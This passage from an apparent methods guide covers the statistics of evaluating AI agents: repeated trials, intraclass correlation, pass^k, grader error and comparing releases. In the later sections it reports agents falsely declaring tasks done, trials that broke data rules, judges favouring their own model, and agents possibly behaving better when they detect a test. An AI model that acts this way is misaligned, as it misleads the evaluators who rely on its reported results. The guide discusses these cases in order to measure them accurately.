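A team running 400 refund trials could use 400 different tasks once each or 20 tasks 20 times each. The 400 tasks give a much better estimate of the population pass rate. Repeats are worth running when new tasks take a lot of work to write, or when the team wants to know which tasks the agent passes only some of the time.

### Where the error comes from

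Suppose the team draws M tasks at random from the population and runs each one N times. Task i has a true pass rate pᵢ, and the average of pᵢ over the population is μ. The observed pass rate on a task can differ from μ because the task may be harder or easier than average, which contributes pᵢ − μ, and because the agent may be lucky or unlucky in its N trials, which contributes the observed rate minus pᵢ.

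The average of (pᵢ − μ)² over the population is the *between-task variance*, B. A single trial of task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of that over the population is the *within-task variance*, W. With N independent trials, the luck of the trials contributes W/N on average. This luck averages zero on hard and easy tasks alike, so the two contributions are uncorrelated and their variances add up to B + W/N. The suite's score is the average over M independent tasks, so

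variance of the score = (B + W/N)/M.

Miller and Milletarì and Kundu both reach this result through a theorem called the law of total variance.

The formula gives the error for the population pass rate. For the fixed-suite pass rate, the choice of tasks adds no error, so the B term disappears and the variance is W/(MN), with W averaged over the tasks in the suite.

In Milletarì and Kundu's population, three quarters of the tasks are hard, with a pass rate of 0.2, and the rest are easy, with a pass rate of 0.8. The mean pass rate μ is therefore 0.35, and the between-task variance is 0.75 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.0675. A trial on either kind of task has variance 0.2 × 0.8, so W = 0.16. The table shows four ways to allocate 400 trials.

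| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error, population pass rate | Standard error, fixed-suite pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 20 | 6.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 13.1 points | 2.0 points |

The precision of a pass rate for a fixed suite depends only on the total number of trials. For the wider population of tasks, repeating the same tasks reduces the within-task variance (W/N) but not the between-task variance (B), while adding tasks reduces both.

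### The error of pooling repeats

*Pooling* repeated trials means treating them as if they were M × N independent tasks and entering n = MN in the binomial formula.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 trials of each of 20 tasks, with true pass rates drawn at random between 0 and 100%. The observed pass rate was 48%. Its standard error as an estimate of the population pass rate was 7.3 percentage points, but pooling the 400 trials gave 2.5. The correct 95% interval was about 34% to 63%, and pooling narrowed it to 43% to 53%.

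The within-task part of the standard error was only 0.020, so even unlimited trials of those 20 tasks would leave a standard error of about 0.07. The pooled standard error would still keep falling, to about 0.011 with 100 trials per task. Pooling is also wrong for the fixed suite, because it overstates the correct standard error, which is the within-task part, 0.020.

The difference is just as large in tests of real agents. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law, and ran each agent eight times per task. The best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 24.0%, with a 95% interval of 20.7% to 27.3%. They computed the interval with a bootstrap that resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's eight results together. The interval implies a standard error of 1.7 points, whereas treating the agent's 3,840 trials as independent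 would have given 0.7.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends the pooled formula in one passage and derives the contradictory two-part formula in another. One of its tests ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the 53 easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use. The pooled formula would give an interval with a half-width of 1.4 points, but the reported half-width is 8.7 points, which matches the spread of the task averages.

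A team can get the population error right without estimating B and W separately. It calculates a pass rate for each task, takes the variance of those rates, divides by the number of tasks and takes the square root. Suppose the retail chain's agent attempts five refund tasks four times each and passes 4, 4, 3, 2 and 0 of the trials:

- The task pass rates are 100%, 100%, 75%, 50% and 0%, with an average of 65%.
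- Their squared distances from the average add up to 0.70. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of tasks, gives a variance of 0.175.
- The standard error for the population is √(0.175/5), or 18.7 points.

For the fixed suite, the team needs W. It multiplies each task's observed p̂(1 − p̂) by N/(N − 1), here 4/3, because a few trials tend to understate the variance. The average over the five tasks is 0.117, so the standard error is √(0.117/20), or 7.6 points. Pooling would give 10.7 points, which is wrong for both purposes. (Five tasks keep the arithmetic short but are far too few for a real estimate.)

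To estimate B as well, the team has to subtract W/N from the variance of the task pass rates, because those rates would vary by luck even if every task were equally hard. Here B is about 0.175 − 0.117/4 = 0.146. Wang tested this correction on pairs of models, with five answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Without the correction, the estimates of between-task variance were off by about 70%, and adding more questions did not help.

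### When the binomial formula is right

With one trial per task, the two-part formula reduces to the binomial one. W is the average of pᵢ − pᵢ², and the average of pᵢ² is μ² + B. So W = μ − μ² − B, which rearranges to

B + W = μ(1 − μ).

With N = 1, the variance of the score is therefore μ(1 − μ)/M, which is the binomial formula with M tasks.

The binomial standard error overstates how much the score would move if the team reran the same suite, because a rerun doesn't draw new tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a coding agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, and it passed 34.4% on average. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but the standard deviation of the ten scores was only 1.5 points. Since 1.5²/2.1² is about 0.5, roughly half of the variance came from differences between runs of the same task, and the rest from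 differences between tasks. This split is approximate, because a standard deviation estimated from ten scores can easily be off by a quarter.

A team that used 2.1 points as the rerun error could dismiss a real change on its fixed suite as noise. If it instead used 1.5 points as the error for the task population, it would be overconfident about tasks outside the suite.

### Intraclass correlation

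The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of a single trial's variance that lies between tasks:

ICC = B/(B + W).

The ICC is also the correlation between two trials of the same randomly drawn task. A repeat is as informative about the population of tasks as a new task when the ICC is 0, but adds no information when it is 1, because each task then either always passes or always fails. For the five refund tasks, the estimated ICC is 0.146/(0.146 + 0.117), or about 0.56.

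Dividing the correct population variance, (B + W/N)/M, by the pooled one, (B + W)/(MN), gives the design effect of repeating tasks:

1 + (N − 1) × ICC.

In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation, the correct standard error was 2.93 times the pooled one, so the design effect (the ratio of the variances) was about 8.6. The 400 trials therefore measured the pass rate about as precisely as 47 tasks run once each.

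*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) checked this formula on real data from 16 language models, which wrote programs for 99 recent LeetCode problems, five times per problem. At the median ICC of 0.744, the formula predicts that correct intervals for new problems are √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99 times as wide as the pooled ones. A bootstrap that resampled problems gave a factor of 2.05.

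Agents that search the web or use other tools show a wider range of ICCs. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their models 64 times on each question and found ICCs from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires a model to combine facts from several documents. More recent agents may be near the top of these ranges. Li and colleagues reported a standard error of 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5 from 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks, which implies an ICC of around 0.8.

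The ICC is useful for planning tests but is a poor grade for an agent. An agent that passed every task 99% of the time would have an ICC of zero, because its pass rate would not differ between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless call values below 0.5 "poor reliability" and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. In their FRAMES results, GPT-5 with web search had the highest accuracy (77%) and the lowest ICC (0.50), while GPT-4o with web search had 64% and 0.74. GPT-5 was somewhat less consistent within tasks, but most of the drop in ICC came from B, which halved because fewer of the questions were hard for GPT-5.

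Researchers also disagree about how many repeats it takes to estimate the ICC. On the hardest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.43 with two trials per question to 0.30 with 64, and they concluded that complex tasks need at least 32. However, their formula for B doesn't subtract W/N, which alone would make the estimate start too high and fall as trials accumulate. Zhou and colleagues do subtract it, and they found that two or three runs on half of their problems predicted the ICC on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Using all five runs only reduced the error to 0.08. Their problems involve a single answer with no tools, so agents may need somewhat more runs, but a small pilot is probably enough for planning.

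### How much precision repeats can buy

Unlimited repeats would reduce the variance of the score from (B + W)/M to B/M, so repeats alone can't lower the standard error for the population below √ICC times its single-trial value.

In Miller's example, true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so B is 1/12, W is 1/6 and the ICC is one third. Compared with one trial per task, two cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. More trials can't cut the variance by more than two thirds, or the standard error by more than 42%.

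Real tasks are often less evenly spread. In Zhou and colleagues' data, models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of problems, either passing every time or failing every time. Repeats could therefore shrink the interval by at most 14% for the median model and at most 23% for the model that varied most.

Miller advises against reducing W by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its text, because the variance can move from within tasks to between them. In the evenly spread case, suppose the questions are true-or-false and the model at zero temperature always gives its more likely answer. Every true pass rate then becomes 0 or 1. W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce the variance at all. The team would also be testing different settings from the ones its customers use.

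### The best number of repeats

If trials are the only cost, one trial per task is best. Mustahsan and colleagues show this by writing the variance for a total of T trials as B/M + W/T. Only the first term depends on how the trials are divided, and it shrinks as the number of tasks, M, grows. In their example, B is five times W. With 400 trials, running 100 tasks four times gives a 68% smaller standard error than running 10 tasks 40 times. Running 400 tasks once would cut the error by a further 47%. Their ratio of five is higher than any they measured, but if B and W were equal, the error would still be 65% smaller with 100 tasks than with 10.

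New tasks are rarely free, though. Vidgen and colleagues drew on 256 professionals to build their 480 tasks and the simulated projects around them.

Suppose a new task costs c_T to write and a trial costs c_R to run. A budget of C pays for M = C/(c_T + N × c_R) tasks, and substituting this into the variance formula gives

variance = (B + W/N) × (c_T + N × c_R)/C.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: B × c_T, W × c_R, N × B × c_R and W × c_T/N. Only the last two depend on N. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting N × B × c_R = W × c_T/N and solving gives

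N = √((c_T/c_R) × (W/B)).

Zhou and colleagues give the same formula. Repeats are worth more when tasks are expensive and when the agent is inconsistent.

If a task costs as much as 20 trials and the two variances are equal, N = √20 ≈ 4.5, so the team should run each task four or five times. The table compares values of N around that optimum for an agent with an 80% pass rate (B = W = 0.08) and a budget worth 1,200 trials.

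| Trials per task | Tasks the budget covers | Standard error, population pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 5.3 points |
| 2 | 54 | 4.7 points |
| 4 | 50 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 48 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 40 | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 30 | 5.3 points |

Anything from two to ten trials per task is nearly as good as the best choice, so the team needs only a rough idea of the costs and variances. Zhou and colleagues found the same for their design, in which five runs per problem is optimal if a problem costs as much as about 88 runs. If problems cost ten times as much, the best number would be about 16, but using five would make the interval only 1.3% wider than using the best number. If they cost a tenth as much, the best number would be 1.6, and using five would make the interval 9% wider.

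The next table applies both calculations to some of the measured ICCs.

| Test | ICC | Largest possible cut in the standard error from repeats | Best trials per task if a task costs 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search, hardest GAIA questions (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.30 | 45% | 7 |
| GPT-5 with search, FRAMES (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.50 | 30% | 4 or 5 |
| Median model, LeetCode problems (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.74 | 14% | 3 |
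| GPT-5 with search, easiest GAIA questions (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.77 | 12% | 2 |

The formula applies to tasks the team still has to write. Existing tasks take no more work to write, so the team should run each of them once before repeating any. The team can also justify more repeats when it compares two releases on the same tasks, because much of the between-task variance then cancels out, as Wang found.

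### What else repeats are good for

Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks once each and passes 80. It might always pass those 80 and always fail the other 20, or it might pass every task 80% of the time. One trial per task can't distinguish these cases, but they need different fixes. If the agent always fails a task, it may lack a tool it needs, while a task it fails only occasionally is within its ability.

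In Vidgen and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of the tasks on all eight attempts and 36.7% at least once. It therefore passed about 23%, or 112 tasks, on some attempts but not others, which its score of 24.0% doesn't show.

It can take many trials to discover that an agent passes a task only some of the time. If the true pass rate is p, the chance of seeing both a pass and a failure in N trials is 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. Five trials will show both results about 94% of the time when the pass rate is 50%, but only 41% of the time when it is 90%. Raising that 41% to 90% would take 22 trials, so an agent that passes a refund task five times out of five could still fail it for one customer in ten.

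Calculating the error for a fixed suite also requires some repeats, because a single trial per task gives no estimate of W. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose estimating it by repeating only some of the tasks. For 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 runs, they run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, then count how often the two runs disagree. They estimate the average over five planned runs of each task. Their intervals for it were narrower on average than those from randomly chosen runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

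A simple version of the idea works for the fixed-suite pass rate. Two trials of a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of pairs that disagree is an estimate of W. If 22 of the 220 pairs (10%) disagree, W is about 0.05. The standard error for one trial on each of the 880 tasks is then √(0.05/880), or 0.75 percentage points. The binomial formula would give 1.7 points for an agent that passes half the tasks.

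Cheng and colleagues choose which tasks to repeat before they see any results. Repeating only the tasks the agent failed would give it a second chance at them without testing whether its passes were lucky.

### Near-duplicate tasks

The formulas so far assume that each task is drawn independently from the population. But a developer who needs 40 refund tasks might write ten orders and make four variants of each. If the variants of an order always pass or fail together, the suite contains only ten independent tasks, and the standard error of the estimated population pass rate is twice what the developer would calculate by treating all 40 as independent.

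*Clustered standard errors* correct for this. Miller's formula starts with the usual squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same group:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/M²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two tasks from the same group, s̄ is the average score of the suite, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. When related tasks tend to score above the average together or below it together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. For groups of equal size, the result is almost the same as taking the standard deviation of the group averages and dividing by the square root of the number of groups.

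The size of the correction depends on how alike the tasks are. The standard error tripled on DROP but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test with several questions per passage. It rose by 88% on MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Those 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 unrelated ones.

Vidgen and colleagues' 480 tasks are also grouped, into 33 simulated projects averaging 14.5 tasks each, and tasks from the same project share its files. Resampling individual tasks doesn't account for this grouping. If the scores of two tasks from the same project had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 13.5 × 0.1 = 2.35, and the standard error would be 2.6 points instead of 1.7.

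Grouping does not affect the error of the fixed-suite pass rate, as long as the trials are independent. For the population pass rate, Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are only a handful of groups, and the remedy is to add groups by writing tasks about new orders.

Rewording a task is a compromise between repeating it and writing a new one. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that benchmarks usually contain a single wording of each question, although models can be sensitive to superficial rephrasing. Five versions of one refund request would test that sensitivity in a way that repeating the same text can't, but they belong to the same group and should count as one task when the team calculates the population error.

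## How much do results vary between identical runs, and which errors do repeats miss?

Rerunning the same few hundred tasks on the same agent typically changes the score by a point or two. Results on individual tasks vary much more. Some errors are the same in every run, so repeating the runs doesn't reveal them.

### Ten runs of the same coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trials to measure this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, with automated tests that check the agent's fix. They combined three models with two *scaffolds*, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands, and tried each combination at two temperatures. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 problems ten times.

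A *run* is one trial of every task. The table gives the average score of the ten runs, with their standard deviation in brackets. The usual temperature is the one each model's developer uses or recommends.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7 points) | 16.4% (1.2 points) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
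| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Within each configuration, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its usual temperature, so a developer who ran it once could have published either figure.

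The standard deviation is easier to apply to another test than the gap between the best and worst runs, which tends to widen as a team adds runs. But it still depends on the number of tasks. An agent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would have one of about 3.4 points on 100 tasks of the same kind.

No configuration varied less at temperature 0 than at its usual temperature, even though a model at temperature 0 always picks its most likely next word and so should in theory produce ten identical runs. Four varied more, although with ten runs each those increases could be chance. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. A team that switched to temperature 0 to stabilize its scores would gain no stability and might measure a worse agent than the one it uses.

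The remaining randomness comes partly from rounding. A computer can get a slightly different total when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token (tokens are words or parts of words). With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference came at the 5th token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of temperature-0 runs with Qwen3-32B, the outputs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second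 searched the whole directory and passed.

But runs of the same task diverge early whether or not their results differ, so a team can't use early divergence to predict which tasks its agent will pass only some of the time.

### Stronger agents

The best commercial models are now much stronger than those three open-weight models, but their average scores seem about as stable. In *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6% in three runs with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. Its scores on single tasks varied much more. Across seven scaffolds, the best and worst of three trials on the same task differed by 15 points on average.

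*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models five times on each of 100 new coding tasks, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five trials for only 9 of them. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and on all five trials for 15. Opus 5.5 could therefore solve more of the tasks, but GPT-6 Astra was more likely to repeat a success.

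Claude Fable 5.1's average score appears to be the most stable in that test, with a run-to-run interval of only ±0.4 points, but its trials of the same task varied the most of the seven models, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Averaging explains part of this difference, since good luck on some tasks cancels bad luck on others. But with 100 independent tasks, a standard deviation of 16.9 points per task implies one of at least 1.7 points for a run's score. Five runs would then give an interval of about ±1.5 points, so the observed ±0.4 was probably luck.

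A standard deviation from five runs can easily be off by a third, and one from three runs by half. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web applications, runs each commercial model three times. The standard deviations range from 0.4 points for Fable 5 to 4.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna on a 100-point scale. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in how much the models' scores vary between runs, but smaller gaps may not.

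When grading is strictly pass or fail, it is easy to count the tasks that an agent passes in some runs and fails in others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs by each of five recent agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Between 27% and 42% of the tasks had mixed results, depending on the agent. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of the open-weight model GLM-5.1 gave mixed results on 16 of 32 test points.

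These shares are rough too. On a second benchmark, Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave inconsistent results on 25% of 87 tasks. When they repeated the measurement on 50 of those tasks with the same settings, they got 46%.

### One task, 52 times

A team that needs only one task done can't average results over other tasks, so it faces the full variation between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents a single task, improving a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 71.5%.

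Six pairings of agent and model each attempted the task 52 times. After trials that broke the task's rules were excluded, the six average scores lay within 0.95 points of one another, while the trials of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 1.07 points. When two pairings that used the same model were compared on the average of three trials each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.02 points, so nearly all of the variation came from differences in the programs the agents wrote.

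Three trials were too few to rank the agents, but keeping the best of three rule-compliant programs raised the median score by 0.81 points, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings.

### Passing once and passing every time

For pass/fail tasks, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent trials of a task passes, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k pass. If the true pass rate on a task is p,

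pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

With p = 0.8 and k = 5, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. Pass@5 matters when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as with the flight program. Pass^5 matters for a refund agent, which has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time.

To estimate either one, a team runs N trials of a task, where N is at least k, and counts the passes, c. The unbiased estimators, which are right on average over many repetitions, are

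pass^k: (c choose k) / (N choose k)

pass@k: 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k trials out of N. Suppose the agent passes four of five trials and k is 2. The five trials contain ten pairs, and in six of them both trials passed, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. The method works because every pair has the same probability, p², of being two passes.

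Squaring the observed pass rate gives 64% instead, but this shortcut is too high on average. With two trials per task, an agent with p = 0.5 passes both trials a quarter of the time, which makes the shortcut 1, and exactly one trial half of the time, which makes it 0.25. The shortcut therefore averages 0.375, while the true pass^2 is 0.25.

For a whole suite, the team estimates pass^k for each task and then averages. Raising the suite's average pass rate to the power k can give a very different answer, as two of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations show:

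| Measure | DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | Devstral-2, nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass^5, averaged over tasks | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| pass^5, from the average pass rate | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| pass@5, averaged over tasks | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass@5, from the average pass rate | 87.9% | 99.4% |

The shortcut of raising the average pass rate to the kth power treats every task as equally hard. Suppose a suite has one task that the agent always passes and one that it passes 60% of the time. The average is 80%, so the shortcut estimates pass^5 as 0.8⁵, or 33%. But the first task has a pass^5 of 100% and the second has 8%, so the suite's pass^5 is 54%. For k = 2, the shortcut underestimates pass^k by exactly the variance in pass rates between tasks.

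If an agent's average pass rate across the suite is 80% and five customers each send a request drawn at random from it, the chance that the agent handles all five correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

### Twenty trials of 507 business tasks

Li and colleagues had each model attempt every Thinkingbox task 20 times, enough to show how much the average can leave out. The tasks cover retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm.

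| Model | Trials passed | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same pass rate, but Opus 5 passed 48% of the tasks all 20 times and GPT-5.4 only 25%. About 62% of Opus 5's failed trials were on tasks it never passed, so a company could avoid most of its failures by identifying those kinds of request and giving them to staff. Only 26% of GPT-5.4's failed trials were on tasks it never passed, and the rest were on tasks it passed at least once.

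Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 30.6% for GPT-5.4, higher than the 25% in the table, because they raise each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power. They chose this estimator because the unbiased one gives zero for any task with fewer than k passes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. Their choice is reasonable for ranking such models, but a team deciding whether to trust an agent should use the unbiased figure.

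The simulated customer's wording also changes from trial to trial, so the results measure how reliably the agent handles a range of similar conversations.

### When the grader is wrong

Suppose the retail chain's agent has a true pass rate of 90% on refunds, and the grader wrongly fails 5% of good trials and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones. In 1,000 trials, the agent succeeds about 900 times, and the grader passes about 855 of those successes and 20 of the 100 failures. The observed pass rate stays near 87.5% however many trials the team runs.

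With 100 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 81% to 94% and includes the true rate. With 10,000 it runs from 86.9% to 88.1% and excludes it. Beyond about 175 trials, the grader's 2.5-point error is larger than the standard error, and the team would learn more by checking the grader than by running the agent again.

If the grader fails a share a of good trials and passes a share b of bad ones, the observed rate tends to

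p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b.

With this grader, an agent with a true pass rate of 80% would score 80%, and one with a true pass rate of 50% would score 57.5%. The grader also shrinks every real difference between two agents by a quarter, because 1 − a − b is 0.75. An improvement from 90% to 94% would appear as three points instead of four.

Some real graders have been much worse than this one. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, which found material faults in the tests or problem statements of 59.4% of them. At least 16% of the benchmark (82 problems) is therefore faulty. Bjarnason and colleagues used this benchmark for all 60,000 of their trials. Their measurements of run-to-run variation still hold, but their pass rates include any errors those faults caused.

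A grader that relies on the agent's own account can be worse still. Li and colleagues found that 85% of 79,853 failed trials by 12 models ended with the agent declaring the work done and asking no further question. A grader that accepted this as proof would have given the models a combined pass rate of about 90% instead of the actual 34%, assuming that all their successful trials ended the same way.

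The rate of false passes can also differ between agents, which distorts comparisons between them. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues traced where the values in passing answers came from. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 of 21 passes had no traceable computation, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5. In the flight study, 10 of 312 trials broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores, so a team that picked the best-scoring program would have chosen one that broke the rules.

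Repeating the grading doesn't reveal whether a judge favors its own model. In *PLE*, Claude Opus 5.5 judged the tasks that had no automatic tests, and it repeated 98.7% of its verdicts on a second pass. But when Gemini 4 Argon judged them instead, Gemini's score rose by 3.6 points and Claude's by only 1.3. Compared with the other judge, each favored its own model, and switching judges changed the gap between the two models' scores by 2.3 points.

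Having people grade a random sample of the trials does expose the automatic grader's error. Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which uses the human grades to estimate the grader's average error and then corrects the full set of results. In the refund example, suppose the grader scores 10,000 trials and people grade 200 of them. In the simplest version, the team adds the average difference between the human and automatic grades, about 2.5 points, to the observed 87.5%. The corrected estimate is close to 90%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 200 human grades alone would give a standard error of 2.1 points, so using the 10,000 automatic grades as well reduces it by only about 0.3 points.

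Arawjo considers this correction worthwhile when the squared correlation between human and judge is at least 0.4, and in the example it is 0.46. High agreement doesn't justify skipping the correction, because even judges that agreed closely with people led to false findings in Arawjo's simulations.

### Faults in the test environment

If one of 20 refund tasks refers to an order missing from the test database, the agent can't pass that task or score above 95%. Failure on every repeat is a clue, but a task that is too hard for the agent also fails every time. Vrdoljak and colleagues required task authors to investigate any task that a strong model failed five times out of five. They also prevented a task from loading unless its author's own solution scored 100% and an untouched copy of the code scored zero. A team can do the same for refunds by carrying out the correct steps by hand and checking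 that the grader passes them.

Simulated customers can be faulty too. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of their simulated customer's replies, and the models flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies, so the true rate is probably lower. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% to 24% depending on which agent the customer talked to, so these errors may not affect all agents equally.

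Teams must also decide how to handle trials that crash or run out of time. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures. Vrdoljak and colleagues discard and rerun such trials, including 27 in which Claude Opus 5.5 reached a limit on steps or output. Scoring those 27 as zero could have lowered its result by about three points, most of its 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. Either rule is defensible if agents rarely run out of steps, but a customer would consider an unfinished refund a failure.

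An environment can also change during a test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but they note that the company hosting a model can change the software behind it at any time. To look for drift, they compared the first and second halves of one batch of trials, and the averages matched to four decimal places. This check would miss a change that happened before the batch began. Alternating between the old and new releases on the same day protects a comparison against changes both before and during a batch.

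### Tests that differ from real use

Vrdoljak and colleagues picked their final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% is weak evidence of how it would do on an ordinary week's requests. Memorisation, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce published solutions or exact problem details for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, and a model can pass such a task repeatedly without being able to solve a new one.

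The customers in Thinkingbox cooperate, stick to one goal and never misremember a detail. Real customers give the wrong order number and change their minds. Running 200 trials instead of 20 would measure more precisely how the agents handle cooperative customers, but it would not test how they handle customers who make mistakes or change their minds.

The flight study contains two errors that repeat runs would not reveal. The instructions described one column of data as the scheduled departure time, but it held the actual departure time, which no forecaster would know in advance. Every trial shared the mistake, so comparisons between agents were fair, but the scores overstate how well anyone could predict delays. When tested on flights from the following year, the finished programs also kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program.

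Finally, an agent may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Round prices or a customer called "Test User" could be enough to signal one. If the refund agent checks eligibility carefully when it detects a test and passes 98% of test requests, but passes only 90% of real ones, the measured pass rate will approach 98% as the team repeats the tests. Some benchmarks disclose the test in the prompt. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' study, every prompt mentioned that hidden tests would grade the result. Removing such cues helps, but the team can only measure the remaining gap by having people grade a random sample of real conversations and comparing that pass rate with the suite's.

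## How large must a gap between two releases be to mean anything?

Suppose the retail chain's old release passes 16 of 20 refund trials and the new release passes 18 of 20, a gap of 10 percentage points. Both scores contain sampling error, so the gap is less certain than either score on its own.

### The standard error of a gap

The variances of independent trials add up when the team adds their scores. The same holds when it subtracts one independently measured pass rate from another, because subtracting only reverses the sign of the product of the two errors, which averages zero either way. The squared standard errors therefore add up:

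standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

When the two releases' standard errors are equal, the standard error of the gap is √2, or about 1.4, times either one. Measuring a gap as precisely as a single pass rate therefore takes twice as many trials of each release, or four times as many in all.

For the refund trials, the two variances are 0.8 × 0.2/20 = 0.008 and 0.9 × 0.1/20 = 0.0045. They add up to 0.0125, and the square root is 0.112, so the gap of 10 points has a standard error of 11 points. The approximate 95% interval runs from −12 to +32 points, so the new release could be far better than the old one or noticeably worse.

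If two releases both have a true pass rate of 85% and each is run 20 times, their measured pass rates will differ by 10 points or more about half the time, even though neither is better.

Miller points out that anyone can apply the formula to published results, as long as both developers report a standard error. In his invented comparison of two models, one leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions and the other by 3.1 points on the 164 problems of HumanEval. The standard errors of these gaps are about 1 and 4.4 points, so only the 2.5-point gap is clearly larger than the noise.

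The formula assumes separate samples. Running both releases on the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, but needs a different calculation.

### False alarms, misses and power

A team comparing two releases might report a difference that doesn't exist (a *false alarm*) or overlook one that does (a *miss*).

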